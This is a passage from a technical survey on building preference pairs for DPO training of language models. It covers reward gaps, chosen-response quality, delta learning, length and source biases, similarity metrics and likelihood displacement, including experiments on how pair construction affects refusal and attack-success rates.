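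Skew also changes which responses a grid spaced in standard deviations picks. *AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) plotted scores for 12 combinations of language model and reward model and found that most were smooth but could be skewed or have several peaks. ArmoRM's scores for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct had a long lower tail on the vast majority of prompts, while its scores for Llama and Mistral models were not unusual. In an extreme case, where the distance below the highest possible score follows an exponential distribution, no response can score above $\mu+\sigma$. The grid point at $\mu+2\sigma$ then always picks the highest-scoring response, and the expected minimum of 200 responses is 4.9 standard deviations below the mean, compared with 2.7 for a normal distribution. A quantile grid would still pick the same ranks.

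The scores can also have two peaks, as *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) found for several mathematics problems with 1,024 responses each. If half the scores are near 0 and half near 10, the mean is 5, but there may be no responses near that score. According to *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026), the top fifth of the scores can follow a normal curve closely even when the rest do not. This helps predict the maximum score, but not the minimum.

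Tied scores affect every grid. Suppose a judge gives whole-number scores, and 150 of 200 responses get an 8, 40 get a 7 and 10 get a 6. The mean is 7.7 and the standard deviation is 0.56. The seven grid points cover only three scores, and 7 of the 21 pair types match responses with equal scores. Ties also make ranks within a tied group arbitrary. For LLM-jp-4, whose judge scored helpfulness from 1 to 10, the team randomly picked one response from those tied for the highest score and up to two from those tied for the lowest. For safety data, the team also required the two scores in a pair to differ by at least one point.

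A single large scoring error can shift a whole grid based on standard deviations. If 199 scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the last score is −15, the point $\mu-2\sigma$ moves from −2.0 to about −3.0, where it will usually pick one of the lowest responses. The same error moves a rank or quantile by at most one place. A designer who wants to control the gap can get most of this protection by using the median instead of the mean and estimating $\sigma$ as the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles divided by 1.35, which equals $\sigma$ for a normal distribution.

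## Setting the quality of the chosen response and the reward gap

The seven-point grid could not separate the effect of a better chosen response from the effect of a wider reward gap, because changing the reward of either response alone changes the gap. To keep the gap constant, a designer who improves the chosen response must raise the rejected one's reward by the same amount.

Let $q_w$ and $q_l$ be the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, and $\Delta = q_w - q_l$ the gap. Suppose that the trained model's win rate $W$ rises by $a$ for each point of reward added to the chosen response, and by $b$ for each point taken off the rejected one. Then

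$$W = c + a\,q_w - b\,q_l = c + (a-b)\,q_w + b\,\Delta$$

Raising the quality of the chosen response by one point has an effect of $a$ if the quality of the rejected response is held fixed, but only $a-b$ if the gap is held fixed. Two studies that agree on $a$ and $b$ can therefore report different effects of "quality" if one fixes the rejected response and the other fixes the gap.

### Five tiers of quality

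Pan and colleagues measured both effects with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had been through supervised fine-tuning (training to reproduce given answers) but no preference training. They gathered several responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, scored them with a Skywork reward model and sorted them into five tiers. They then trained the model with DPO on seven combinations of tiers, three times each. Before DPO, its length-controlled win rate was 12.7 per cent.

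| Chosen (mean score) | Rejected (mean score) | Gap | Win rate, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best (−0.9) | Worst (−8.5) | 7.6 | 36.5 |
| Best (−0.9) | Low (−4.9) | 4.0 | 34.5 |
| Best (−0.9) | Medium (−4.2) | 3.3 | 34.2 |
| Best (−0.9) | High (−3.2) | 2.3 | 33.6 |
| High (−3.2) | Worst (−8.5) | 5.3 | 30.9 |
| Medium (−4.2) | Worst (−8.5) | 4.4 | 26.7 |
| Low (−4.9) | Worst (−8.5) | 3.6 | 25.8 |

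Raising the chosen response from low to best increased the win rate by 10.7 points, while lowering the rejected response from high to worst increased it by 2.9. Per point of reward, that makes $a$ about 2.7 and $b$ about 0.5. The pattern was similar but weaker on a second dataset, Open Assistant 2, where better chosen responses raised the win rate from 15.2 to 20.9 per cent. With the best chosen responses, the win rate stayed between 19.2 and 20.9 per cent regardless of the rejected response's tier.

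Other abilities changed less. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was between 78.6 and 80.8 per cent for all seven UltraFeedback combinations. Every Open Assistant 2 combination made the model worse at following precise instructions, and low-tier chosen responses lowered the score most, from 74.3 to 66.5 per cent.

### Changing the gap alone

To test this more closely, Pan and colleagues built six more datasets from UltraFeedback. Datasets B and D reuse chosen responses from one of the other datasets and rejected responses from another.

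| Dataset | Chosen score | Rejected score | Gap | Win rate, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.98 | −6.53 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| B (chosen from A, rejected from C) | −2.98 | −4.90 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| C | −3.56 | −4.90 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| D (chosen from C, rejected from F) | −3.56 | −8.08 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| E | −5.15 | −8.61 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| F | −6.59 | −8.08 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

When the reward gap was roughly constant, higher-quality chosen responses raised the win rate by 8.7 points (A against E) and 7.1 points (C against F). Wider gaps raised it by 4.6 points (A against C) and 3.0 points (E against F). The paper describes chosen quality as constant in these last two comparisons, but the chosen responses in the datasets with wider gaps also scored higher, by 0.58 and 1.44 points of reward. When the chosen responses were identical, a wider gap added only 1.4 points (A against B) and 0.8 points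 (D against C).

We can use dataset B to split the 4.6-point difference between A and C. Going from C to B changes only the chosen responses and adds 3.2 points, and going from B to A changes only the rejected ones and adds the other 1.4. So about 70 per cent of the apparent effect of the gap came from slightly better chosen responses. The remaining 1.4 points is smaller than the sampling error of about 1.7 points for a single win rate on 805 prompts, so the true effect could be close to zero. However, no dataset had an average gap below 1.3, so we can't tell from this experiment what happens when the two responses are almost equally good.

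The density-ratio formula suggests why the rejected response matters so little. Suppose three responses are equally likely under the reference policy, $\beta=1$, and the chosen response is the first one 90 per cent of the time and each of the others 5 per cent. If the rejected responses have shares of either 10, 80 and 10 per cent or 10, 10 and 80 per cent, the optimal policy produces the first response 94 per cent of the time. The rejected responses matter much more when they resemble the chosen ones. If both have shares of 90, 5 and 5 per cent, the ratios are all 1 and the optimal policy is the same as the reference policy.

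### When DPO becomes supervised fine-tuning

The rejected response matters least of all when the current policy writes it. As the section on generating responses explained, the average push from such responses is zero, which leaves supervised training on the chosen ones. Keeping the next term of the logistic function, $\sigma(z)\approx\frac12+\frac z4$, adds the KL penalty. For small $\beta$, Pan and colleagues show that training then approximately minimises

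$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

With their $\beta$ of 0.1, the penalty has a weight of only 0.05. As the policy improves, its rejected responses also improve and the reward gap narrows, but according to this formula, training continues much as before.

In their test, this form of DPO differed from supervised fine-tuning by less than one percentage point on every benchmark except the win rate. This only weakly supports the theorem. The theorem doesn't apply to ordinary DPO with the best responses as chosen and the worst as rejected, which had a win rate on UltraFeedback between those of the other two methods. With all three methods, most of the gain comes from imitating the best responses.

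The theorem also applies with the roles reversed. If the policy writes the chosen responses and a different model writes the rejected ones, the average push from the chosen responses is zero at the start of training. The policy then learns initially only by moving away from the rejected responses, so their quality can matter a great deal.

### Learning from two weak responses

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can improve by training on pairs in which neither response is better than what it already writes, as long as one is better than the other. Supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen responses would make the model worse or leave it unchanged.

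Their simplest experiment counts bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 per response. After supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs with three headings in the chosen response and two in the rejected one, it wrote 81.1, turning almost every word into a heading. With the pairs reversed, it wrote 1.1, and with three headings in both responses, it wrote 6.1. DPO thus moved the number of headings in the direction of the difference between the paired responses. A small but consistent difference was enough to produce an undesirable result far beyond the chosen responses.

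In a more realistic test, Geng and colleagues removed all UltraFeedback responses from models about as good as Llama 3.2 3B Instruct or better. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks.

| Model | Before | Supervised fine-tuning on chosen | DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

They also tested nearly the reverse of the theorem's setup, pairing the 8B model's own answers with those of the 3B model. DPO raised the 8B model's average from 63.9 to 64.3 when its own answers were chosen and lowered it to 63.2 when they were rejected. Supervised fine-tuning on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7. These differences are small, but they are in the directions the hypothesis predicts.

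The largest test used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the model that Pan and colleagues trained. For every prompt, Geng and colleagues took the chosen response from Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct and the rejected one from the 1.5B version, without scoring either. Training on these pairs raised the model's average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 preference data, whose responses came from much larger models and cost about $10,000 to score, raised it to 63.0. GPT-4o rated the original chosen responses 4.44 out of 5 on average and the 3B model's responses 3.98.

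However, the 3B model's own average is 57.5, slightly above the 57.2 of Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the model it was used to train. It also scores 63.1 on a mathematics benchmark where Tülu-3-8B-SFT scores 31.2. Pairs from the 1.5B and 0.5B versions are a harder test because the 1.5B model averages only 45.8, but training on them still raised Tülu-3-8B-SFT's average from 57.2 to 59.3. Its accuracy on GSM8K, where the 1.5B model scores 66.2, rose from 76.0 to 79.8.

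### Why the difference can teach more than either response

Geng and colleagues analyse a simple classifier that labels each input $x$ by the sign of $\langle\theta,x\rangle$, where $x$ follows a standard normal distribution in $d$ dimensions. The true labels come from a vector $\theta^*$. If the angle between $\theta$ and $\theta^*$ is $\varphi$, the accuracy is $1-\varphi/\pi$. A student trains to prefer the labels of a better teacher, $\theta_c$, to those of a worse one, $\theta_r$, with the loss

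$$-\big[\log p_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\log p_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big]$$

The average update is proportional to

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|}-\frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

The component of this vector along $\theta^*$ is $\cos\varphi_c-\cos\varphi_r$, which is positive whenever $\theta_c$ is the better teacher, even if both are poor. The rest comes from the teachers' mistakes, and it harms the student if it reinforces the student's own mistakes. This rarely happens in high dimensions, because the mistakes of randomly chosen teachers are almost orthogonal to the student's. For a student with 80 per cent accuracy and teachers with 70 and 60 per cent, at least 90 per cent of such teacher pairs can improve the student if $d$ is above 2,000.

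The theorem guarantees an improvement, though possibly a tiny one. If all the mistakes in this example are orthogonal to each other, the student's accuracy peaks at 80.2 per cent. With much longer training it falls towards 57 per cent, below either teacher, because the student aligns with the difference between them. If the two teachers err in the same direction, most of their mistakes cancel in the subtraction, and the student can reach 87 per cent. Related models probably make similar mistakes, which may be a reason to take both responses from one model family, as in the experiments.

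### When both findings hold

Geng and colleagues tested the limits of the effect by training Tülu-3-8B-SFT on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B parameters, always using the larger model's response as the chosen one. Performance rose with the average gap between GPT-4o's ratings of the two responses up to about 0.55 points on a scale of 1 to 5, then levelled off. It also levelled off once the model that wrote the chosen responses was about as good as the model being trained. Chosen responses from the much weaker 1.5B model helped less than expected from their rating gap.

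These limits partly reconcile the two studies. If the gaps that Pan and colleagues tested were already wide enough, widening them further would add little. The two studies' scores come from different judges, so we can't check this directly. Pan and colleagues' results also contain signs of delta learning, since even dataset F, with the worst chosen responses, raised the win rate from 12.7 to 21.3 per cent. But they don't report how the untrained model's own responses scored, so some of this gain may come from imitating better answers.

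Studies disagree about how much it helps to improve chosen responses that are already better than the model's own. Geng and colleagues found that it hardly helped, whereas Pan and colleagues found gains up to the highest quality tier. The results may differ partly because the studies measured different things. An 8.7-point gain in the win rate adds only 0.8 points when averaged across 11 benchmarks. Between datasets E and A, accuracy on GSM8K rose by only 0.7 points, and scores for general knowledge and instruction-following rose by about 3 points each.

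A developer without strong responses can therefore still use pairs that differ clearly in quality, preferably with chosen responses about as good as the model's own. When strong responses are available, improving the chosen response is a better use of effort than finding a worse rejected one, at least for open-ended conversation.

Training on pairs with a positive gap doesn't always improve the model. Training Tülu-3-8B-SFT to prefer the 72B model's responses over those of the 32B or 14B model made it worse. The probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell during training, and Geng and colleagues suspect the model was learning to avoid good answers because even the rejected ones were far better than its own.

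### Filtering existing pairs by their gap

A developer with an existing dataset can't improve the chosen responses without generating new ones, but can drop some pairs. Studies disagree about which pairs to keep, and they measure the reward gap differently.

In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) train a reward model on all the human labels, compute the absolute difference between its two scores for each pair, and train a second reward model on the pairs with the largest differences. They used Anthropic's dataset of human judgements on helpfulness and harmlessness, trained policies by reinforcement learning, and had GPT-4 compare the policies' responses with the dataset's chosen responses. The table shows each method's best win rate, in per cent, across several subset sizes.

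| Model | All pairs | Random subset | Largest gaps | Share kept with largest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8 | 61.5 | 69.9 | 40 |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1 | 80.5 | 89.8 | 60 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3 | 68.8 | 75.0 | 50 |

For DPO, the gap was measured by the implicit reward of a DPO model already trained on the dataset. Keeping the top 60 per cent raised the win rate from 66.8 to 73.6 per cent. Choosing the best subset size after seeing the results somewhat inflates these gains, but most are too large to be explained by that choice.

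Lin and colleagues' theoretical argument is less convincing. It compares the loss from one label with the average loss over many labels, assuming that the recorded winner is the more likely one. For a pair with gap $d$ and win chance $p=\sigma(d)$, the two losses differ by $(1-p)d$. They average the square of this difference as if $p$ and $d$ were independent, and conclude that a high $p$ makes it small. But $p$ depends on $d$, and the difference is 0.09 for a gap of 0.2, 0.28 for 1.3 and 0.07 for 4. The formula therefore gives no reason to drop the closest pairs.

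Label noise is a better reason. When GPT-4 judged 512 of the pairs 12 times each, it agreed with the human label on 83 per cent of pairs in the fifth with the largest gaps, but on less than half of pairs in the fifth with the smallest.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, instead keep the 10 per cent of pairs with the smallest gaps. They calculate the gaps using the implicit reward of a Llama 3 model already trained with DPO, which is separate from the model they go on to train. Trained on this subset, Tülu-3-8B-SFT reached the following length-controlled win rates, in per cent.

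| Dataset | All pairs | Random 10 per cent | Smallest gaps, 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (human labels) | 17.8 | 16.6 | 17.9 |
| Skywork | 18.1 | 19.6 | 20.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 18.7 | 18.6 | 19.9 |

The advantage over a random subset is about one point. SDPO, a rival method that favours pairs with large gaps and less reward-model uncertainty, did no better than a random subset on any of the four datasets.

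DPO weights each pair by $\sigma(-\text{gap})$, where the gap is the difference between the implicit rewards that the model being trained gives the two responses. Qi and colleagues argue from this weighting that small gaps give larger gradients, but a gap measured by another model doesn't affect the weight.

The method also ranks gaps by their signed value, so it first picks the pairs with the most negative gaps, where the aligned model scores the rejected response higher than the chosen one. If the model's scores contradict more than 10 per cent of the labels, as seems likely for human judgements, the whole subset consists of such pairs. The labels in these pairs may correct the model's errors, or they may be mistakes. Lin and colleagues use an absolute gap, which would also keep strongly negative pairs, although a reward model trained on the same labels should produce few of them.

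The studies conflict most directly on Anthropic's data. Lin and colleagues report that reward models trained on the pairs with the smallest gaps were less than 50 per cent accurate. Qi and colleagues trained a reward model on the tenth of pairs with the smallest gaps and measured 70.5 per cent on RewardBench, a standard test, compared with 68.0 per cent for a random tenth and 71.1 per cent for all the data. The two teams used different tests and defined the gap differently, so a fair comparison would apply both filters to the same scores and keep the same share of pairs.

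### A margin taken from the distribution of gaps

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, keep every pair but greatly weaken its influence once its gap is large enough. They measure the gap by the policy's own probabilities, with no outside reward. If $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the average log probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected responses, the gap and the loss are

$$m=\frac{a_w-a_l}{|a_w+a_l|}, \qquad \mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{LeakyReLU}(\xi-m)^2\big]$$

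LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones towards zero. With $a_w=-0.8$ and $a_l=-1.2$, for example, $m$ is 0.2. Training pushes this pair further apart until $m$ reaches the margin $\xi$, after which the pair has almost no effect on training.

The developer computes $m$ for every pair before training and sets $\xi$ at a high percentile of those values. Fan and colleagues recommend the 95th percentile for data labelled by a strong reward model, which they expect to contain closer pairs, and the 99.9th for data labelled by a weaker one. In all four of their settings, the length-controlled win rate was 1.9 to 3.3 points higher than with SimPO.

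The choice of percentile matters a great deal. With labels from a strong reward model, Llama 3 8B Instruct had a win rate of 57.5 per cent at the 95th percentile and 19.2 per cent at the 99.9th, where it began to repeat itself. With weaker labels, Mistral 7B Instruct had a win rate of 29.3 per cent at the 95th percentile and 33.2 per cent at the 99.9th.

A developer can't tell from the distribution of $m$ which percentile to use. The 95th percentile of $m$ was 0.35 for Llama 3 with the strong labels and 0.33 with the weaker ones, so the supposedly closer pairs were slightly further apart. The median was zero in all four datasets, so the untrained policy gave the rejected response the higher average probability about as often as the chosen one. This gap therefore shows how far training has separated two responses, but it is a poor measure of how much they differ in quality.

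### Pairing rules in open recipes

Geng and colleagues report that Tülu 3's developers generated responses to 271,000 prompts with models such as Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, then had GPT-4o score them. For each prompt, they used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and a lower-scoring response as the rejected one. The developers of OLMo 2, another fully open model, used an almost identical procedure. The 2026 recipe for LLM-jp-4 instead uses max-min pairing.

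## Controlling the other differences between two responses

Two pairs with the same reward gap can teach a policy different things. In one pair, the chosen response may correct a mistake in the rejected one and otherwise match it word for word. In another, it may also be twice as long, use bullet points and come from a different model. The label doesn't show which of these differences made the chosen response better, so a policy trained with DPO can learn any of them.

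### How pairs teach length

Suppose the chosen response in every pair is one unit better and one unit longer than the rejected one. Let the implicit reward gap be $u = w_q\,\Delta q + w_\ell\,\Delta\ell$, where $\Delta q$ and $\Delta\ell$ are the differences in quality and length. Since both differences always equal 1, the loss depends only on the sum $w_q + w_\ell$. Training that starts both weights at zero raises them equally, so length contributes half of the learned reward gap. A response that is one unit longer and one unit worse than another then gets the same implicit reward.

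The first update to $w_\ell$ is proportional to the average of $\Delta\ell$. If the chosen response is one unit longer in a share $p$ of the pairs and one unit shorter in the rest, this average is $2p-1$. It is 1 if the chosen response is always longer, 0.4 if it is longer in 70 per cent of pairs, and zero if it is longer in half of them. A designer can therefore leave the lengths within each pair unmatched, as long as the longer response is chosen about half the time at each level of the quality gap.

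Human labels can carry the same length bias. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports that training with DPO on MultiPref, a human-annotated dataset, made a 0.5B model's answers 96 tokens longer and an 8B model's 68 tokens longer. Some of this increase may be an improvement, since longer answers are sometimes better. R-DPO, a variant meant to correct for length, removed 77 to 89 per cent of the increase but left the policy with a slight preference for shorter responses. SamPO, another correction, made answers even longer than DPO did. The judge ranked the 8B models in order of their length, so its scores can't show which method produced the best answers.

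According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), an older reward model based on DeBERTa favours wordy answers, while some of the best current ones overcorrect and penalise them. Max-min pairing would pass either bias on to the policy.

### When the source predicts the label

Length is one of many features that can predict the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, analyse datasets in which one model writes every chosen response and a weaker one writes every rejected response. Suppose the two models use bullet points in shares $p_c$ and $p_r$ of their answers. Someone who guesses the label from bullet points alone, and tosses a coin when both responses or neither have them, is right with probability

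$$\mathrm{Acc} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the better model uses bullet points in 80 per cent of its responses and the other model in 50 per cent, a rule that picks the response with bullet points, and guesses when both or neither have them, will find the better model's response 65 per cent of the time. Collecting more pairs doesn't lower this figure. The overall figure can also hide stronger shortcuts within topics. Suppose the better model uses bullet points 60 percentage points more often than the other in mathematics and 60 points less often in conversation. In a dataset split evenly between the two topics, bullet points alone don't predict which response came from the better model, but someone who also knows the topic can use them to pick correctly 80 per cent of the time.

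Curci and colleagues tested this with OLMo 2 1B. Training on the model's original preference data, which has responses from many models and labels from a language model judge, raised its average on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. When they regenerated the responses with single pairs of models and always chose the larger model's response, the average fell by 0.14 points, even though their loss divides each implicit reward by the response's length. Adding more generators, still without a judge, recovered part of the difference for most of the models they trained. The result conflicts with that of Geng and colleagues, who matched the performance of the Tülu 3 data with a single pair of generators, but they trained a larger model and used different generators.

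Shortcuts of this kind may be most harmful in safety training. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 10,000 safety prompts, building the pairs in several ways. They gave each model 100 harmful requests and used GPT-4o to judge whether the model complied. The table shows the share of requests the models complied with, averaged across the six models.

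| Pairs | Successful attacks, per cent |
|---|---|
| Human-chosen response over the model's own | 57 |
| Larger model's response over the model's own | 55 |
| GPT-4o's response over the model's own | 54 |
| Best and worst from six models of similar size | 28 |
| Original human-labelled pairs | 26 |
| Best and worst from 11 models | 22 |
| Best and worst of the model's own responses | 14 |

On general benchmarks, these datasets gave almost identical results. When GPT-4o's responses were the chosen ones, the DPO loss fell to nearly zero within a few steps, and a simple linear classifier separated chosen from rejected responses almost perfectly. The obvious surface features don't explain this. For pairs with human-chosen responses, matching average lengths lowered one model's attack rate from 51 to 49 per cent. Cleaning up the formatting raised it to 60 per cent, and matching the responses'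 relevance to the prompt raised it to 53 per cent.

Shortcuts are probably only part of the explanation. The first three datasets always reject the model's own response, even if it is a proper refusal and the other response is not. In the "best and worst" datasets, a reward model chooses which response to reject. The fairest test of mixing sources is therefore the comparison between 11 models (22 per cent) and one (14 per cent). A simpler check that looks for stock refusal phrases reverses even this order, with 36 per cent for 11 models and 54 per cent for one, so the advantage of a single source depends on how one measures safety.

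The findings of Wang and colleagues, who recommend using one model, are compatible with those of Curci and colleagues, who recommend using many. In both studies, the worst data came from fixed roles, where a response's source determines its label. When one model writes both responses, its habits are equally common in both before labelling. Each model's habits also appear in both preferred and rejected responses when many models contribute and a judge picks the winner, though a judge who favours some style can reintroduce the bias.

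### Reward gap per unit of difference

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, try to measure all these unwanted differences at once. Their distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM) divides the reward gap by the distance between the two responses:

$$\mathrm{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta)-0.5}{e_\Delta+p_\Delta+1}$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the reward gap, $e_\Delta$ is the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between their log probabilities under the reference policy. The reward gaps in this study are small (about 0.01 to 0.04), so the numerator is almost exactly $r_\Delta/4$. Doubling both the gap and the distance therefore leaves DCRM about the same.

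The study compares three types of dataset. In the first, a reward model picks the best and worst of five responses from the same model. In the second, the two responses come from different models, and a reward model picks the winner. In the third, they also come from different models, but the stronger model's response is always the winner. The table shows the results for Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, whose length-controlled win rate was 14.2 per cent before training.

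| Source | Winner | $e_\Delta$ | $p_\Delta$ | $r_\Delta$ | DCRM ($\times 10^5$) | Win rate, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Reward model's choice | 434 | 120 | 0.042 | 7.5 | 22.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Reward model's choice | 370 | 85 | 0.017 | 3.2 | 24.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Reward model's choice | 526 | 176 | 0.021 | 1.7 | 19.4 |
| Gemma and Mistral | Reward model's choice | 542 | 228 | 0.020 | 1.2 | 20.0 |
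| Gemma and Mistral | Always Gemma | 542 | 228 | 0.010 | 0.4 | 10.3 |

The last two rows are the cleanest comparison because they contain the same texts. The reward model preferred Gemma's response in about 70 per cent of pairs, so always choosing Gemma reverses roughly 30 per cent of the labels. It also means that the source perfectly predicts the label. The win rate fell by half, and the trained model acquired traits of Gemma's responses, such as using more emojis. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the worse labels from the effect of the source predicting the label.

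Across many trained models, the average DCRM of the training data correlated at 0.59 with the improvement in win rate. The correlation was 0.43 for the reward gap alone, −0.51 for edit distance and −0.55 for the difference in log probability. Huang and Goyal's method, best-of-$N^2$ pairing, compares all pairs in a pool and takes the one with the highest DCRM instead of the one with the largest reward gap. The table shows win rates in per cent.

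| Pool | Llama 2 7B, original pairs | Llama 2 7B, highest DCRM | Llama 3.2 1B, original pairs | Llama 3.2 1B, highest DCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own responses | 22.4 | 22.4 | 22.8 | 24.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 15.5 | 17.4 | 19.4 | 21.7 |
| Gemma and Mistral | 14.1 | 16.8 | 20.0 | 24.5 |

The gains in the last row look largest, but the original pairs there used one response from each model, while the new method could choose among several. In the other rows, three of the four win rates rose by about 2 points, not much more than the sampling error of a single win rate (up to about 1.5 points).

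For Llama 2 7B with its own responses, removing the reward gap from the formula, so that the method picks the most similar pair, lowered the win rate from 22.4 to 14.8 per cent. Removing edit distance raised the win rate to 24.0 per cent but lowered the score on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, from 16.1 to 14.6. The evidence for keeping a large reward gap is therefore much stronger than the evidence for keeping a small edit distance. Neither distance accounts for length, so DCRM may also favour short responses, which have fewer tokens to differ in.

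### When the chosen response loses probability

Very similar pairs carry their own risk, since the DPO loss can fall even if both responses become less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen response's probability. This is harmless if the probability goes to equally good responses. But when they trained OLMo 1B on a single prompt to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became much more likely.

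The mechanism is easiest to see with one-word answers. The model turns the prompt into a vector $h$, and the score of each token $z$ is the inner product of $h$ with that token's own vector $W_z$. DPO moves $h$ in the direction $W_+ - W_-$, the chosen token's vector minus the rejected one's. If only $h$ changes, a small step of size $\eta$ changes log probabilities by

$$\Delta\log\pi(z) \approx \eta\,\big\langle W_z-\bar W,\; W_+-W_-\big\rangle, \qquad \bar W=\sum_{z}\pi(z)\,W_z$$

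A token gains probability only if its vector lies further in that direction than the model's current average.

For example, suppose each word's vector is a single number, running from negative to positive meaning, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at 1. The difference between "No" and "Never" is +1, so training moves towards positive meanings. Starting from probabilities of 0.85 for "No", 0.05 for "Never" and 0.10 for "Yes", a total movement of 2 changes these to 0.13, 0.001 and 0.86. The loss has fallen, because "No" is now about 126 times as likely as "Never" instead of 17 times. But the model now usually answers "Yes", because "No" and "Never" share most of their meaning and subtracting one vector from the other removes the part they share.

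For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the model's hidden vectors at each token. If $H_+$ and $H_-$ are the sums of these vectors over the chosen and rejected responses, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_+,H_-\rangle - \|H_+\|^2$$

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability, but the score also depends on length. If the chosen response has $n_+$ tokens, the rejected response has $n_-$ tokens, and both have the same average hidden vector $m$, the score equals $n_+(n_--n_+)\|m\|^2$, which is positive whenever the rejected response is longer. Filtering on this score could introduce a length bias, so Razin and colleagues normalise the score by length first.

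They tested the score by training three models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, each group taken from a different point in the score's ranking. Chosen responses lost more probability as the score rose, and gained probability at the lowest scores. Edit distance did not predict the effect. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several studies attribute displacement to pairs of similar responses but measure similarity in different ways, so their advice may apply to different pairs.

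In a safety experiment, Razin and colleagues sampled two responses to each harmful prompt from the model being trained and labelled refusals as better. For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Training on the full set of pairs with DPO lowered the refusal rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and that of Gemma 2B from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent. Training only on the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores for hidden-vector similarity prevented the drop, as did keeping up to 15 per cent. Most of the pairs kept had one refusal and one non-refusal. A designer could find such pairs without hidden vectors by dropping those in which both responses are refusals or neither is.

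### Changing the loss instead

The designer can also keep the pairs and change the loss. Bounded DPO (BDPO), the method in *Rethinking DPO*, replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BDPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_{\text{mix}}(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \pi_{\text{mix}}=\lambda\pi_\theta+(1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}$$

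Here $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward from the DPO loss, and $\hat r_{\text{mix}}$ is the same quantity with $\pi_{\text{mix}}$ in place of $\pi_\theta$. The mixture never falls below $(1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$, so pushing the rejected response towards zero can reduce the loss only so far. To go further, the policy has to raise the chosen response. At the start, the mixture equals the reference policy. If the loss on a pair never rises above its starting value, then

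$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} \;\ge\; \frac{\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} \;\ge\; 1-\lambda$$

With $\lambda=0.5$, the chosen response keeps at least half its original probability. The proof covers a dataset with a single pair. In a larger dataset, the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises, and the guarantee then fails for those pairs.

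On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, Qwen2.5 0.5B scored 27.2 with BDPO and 25.3 with DPO, and the 7B version scored 74.3 with BDPO and 72.7 with DPO. These gains are only suggestive, because IFEval has 541 prompts and each score therefore has a standard error of nearly 2 points. On GSM8K, the smaller model scored 30.0 with BDPO and 27.5 with DPO.

Another common remedy adds supervised training on the chosen responses. This also stopped the fall in refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. *Rethinking DPO* points out that the supervised term can easily outweigh the DPO term. With a weight of 1 and $\beta=0.1$, it pushes up the chosen response's probability at least 10 times as strongly as the DPO term does.

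Preventing displacement doesn't necessarily make a better model. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) found that a supervised term largely stopped chosen responses from losing probability, but the model still got worse at tasks outside its training data. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked chosen responses that had become less likely after one pass through a summarisation dataset. In the second pass, 99.99 per cent of them became even less likely with DPO, compared with 10.91 per cent with SquaredPO, the loss the paper proposes. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) trained 20 variants of DPO five times each on a 1.5B model, and none was significantly better than plain DPO after correction for the number of comparisons.

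### Rejected responses from smaller models

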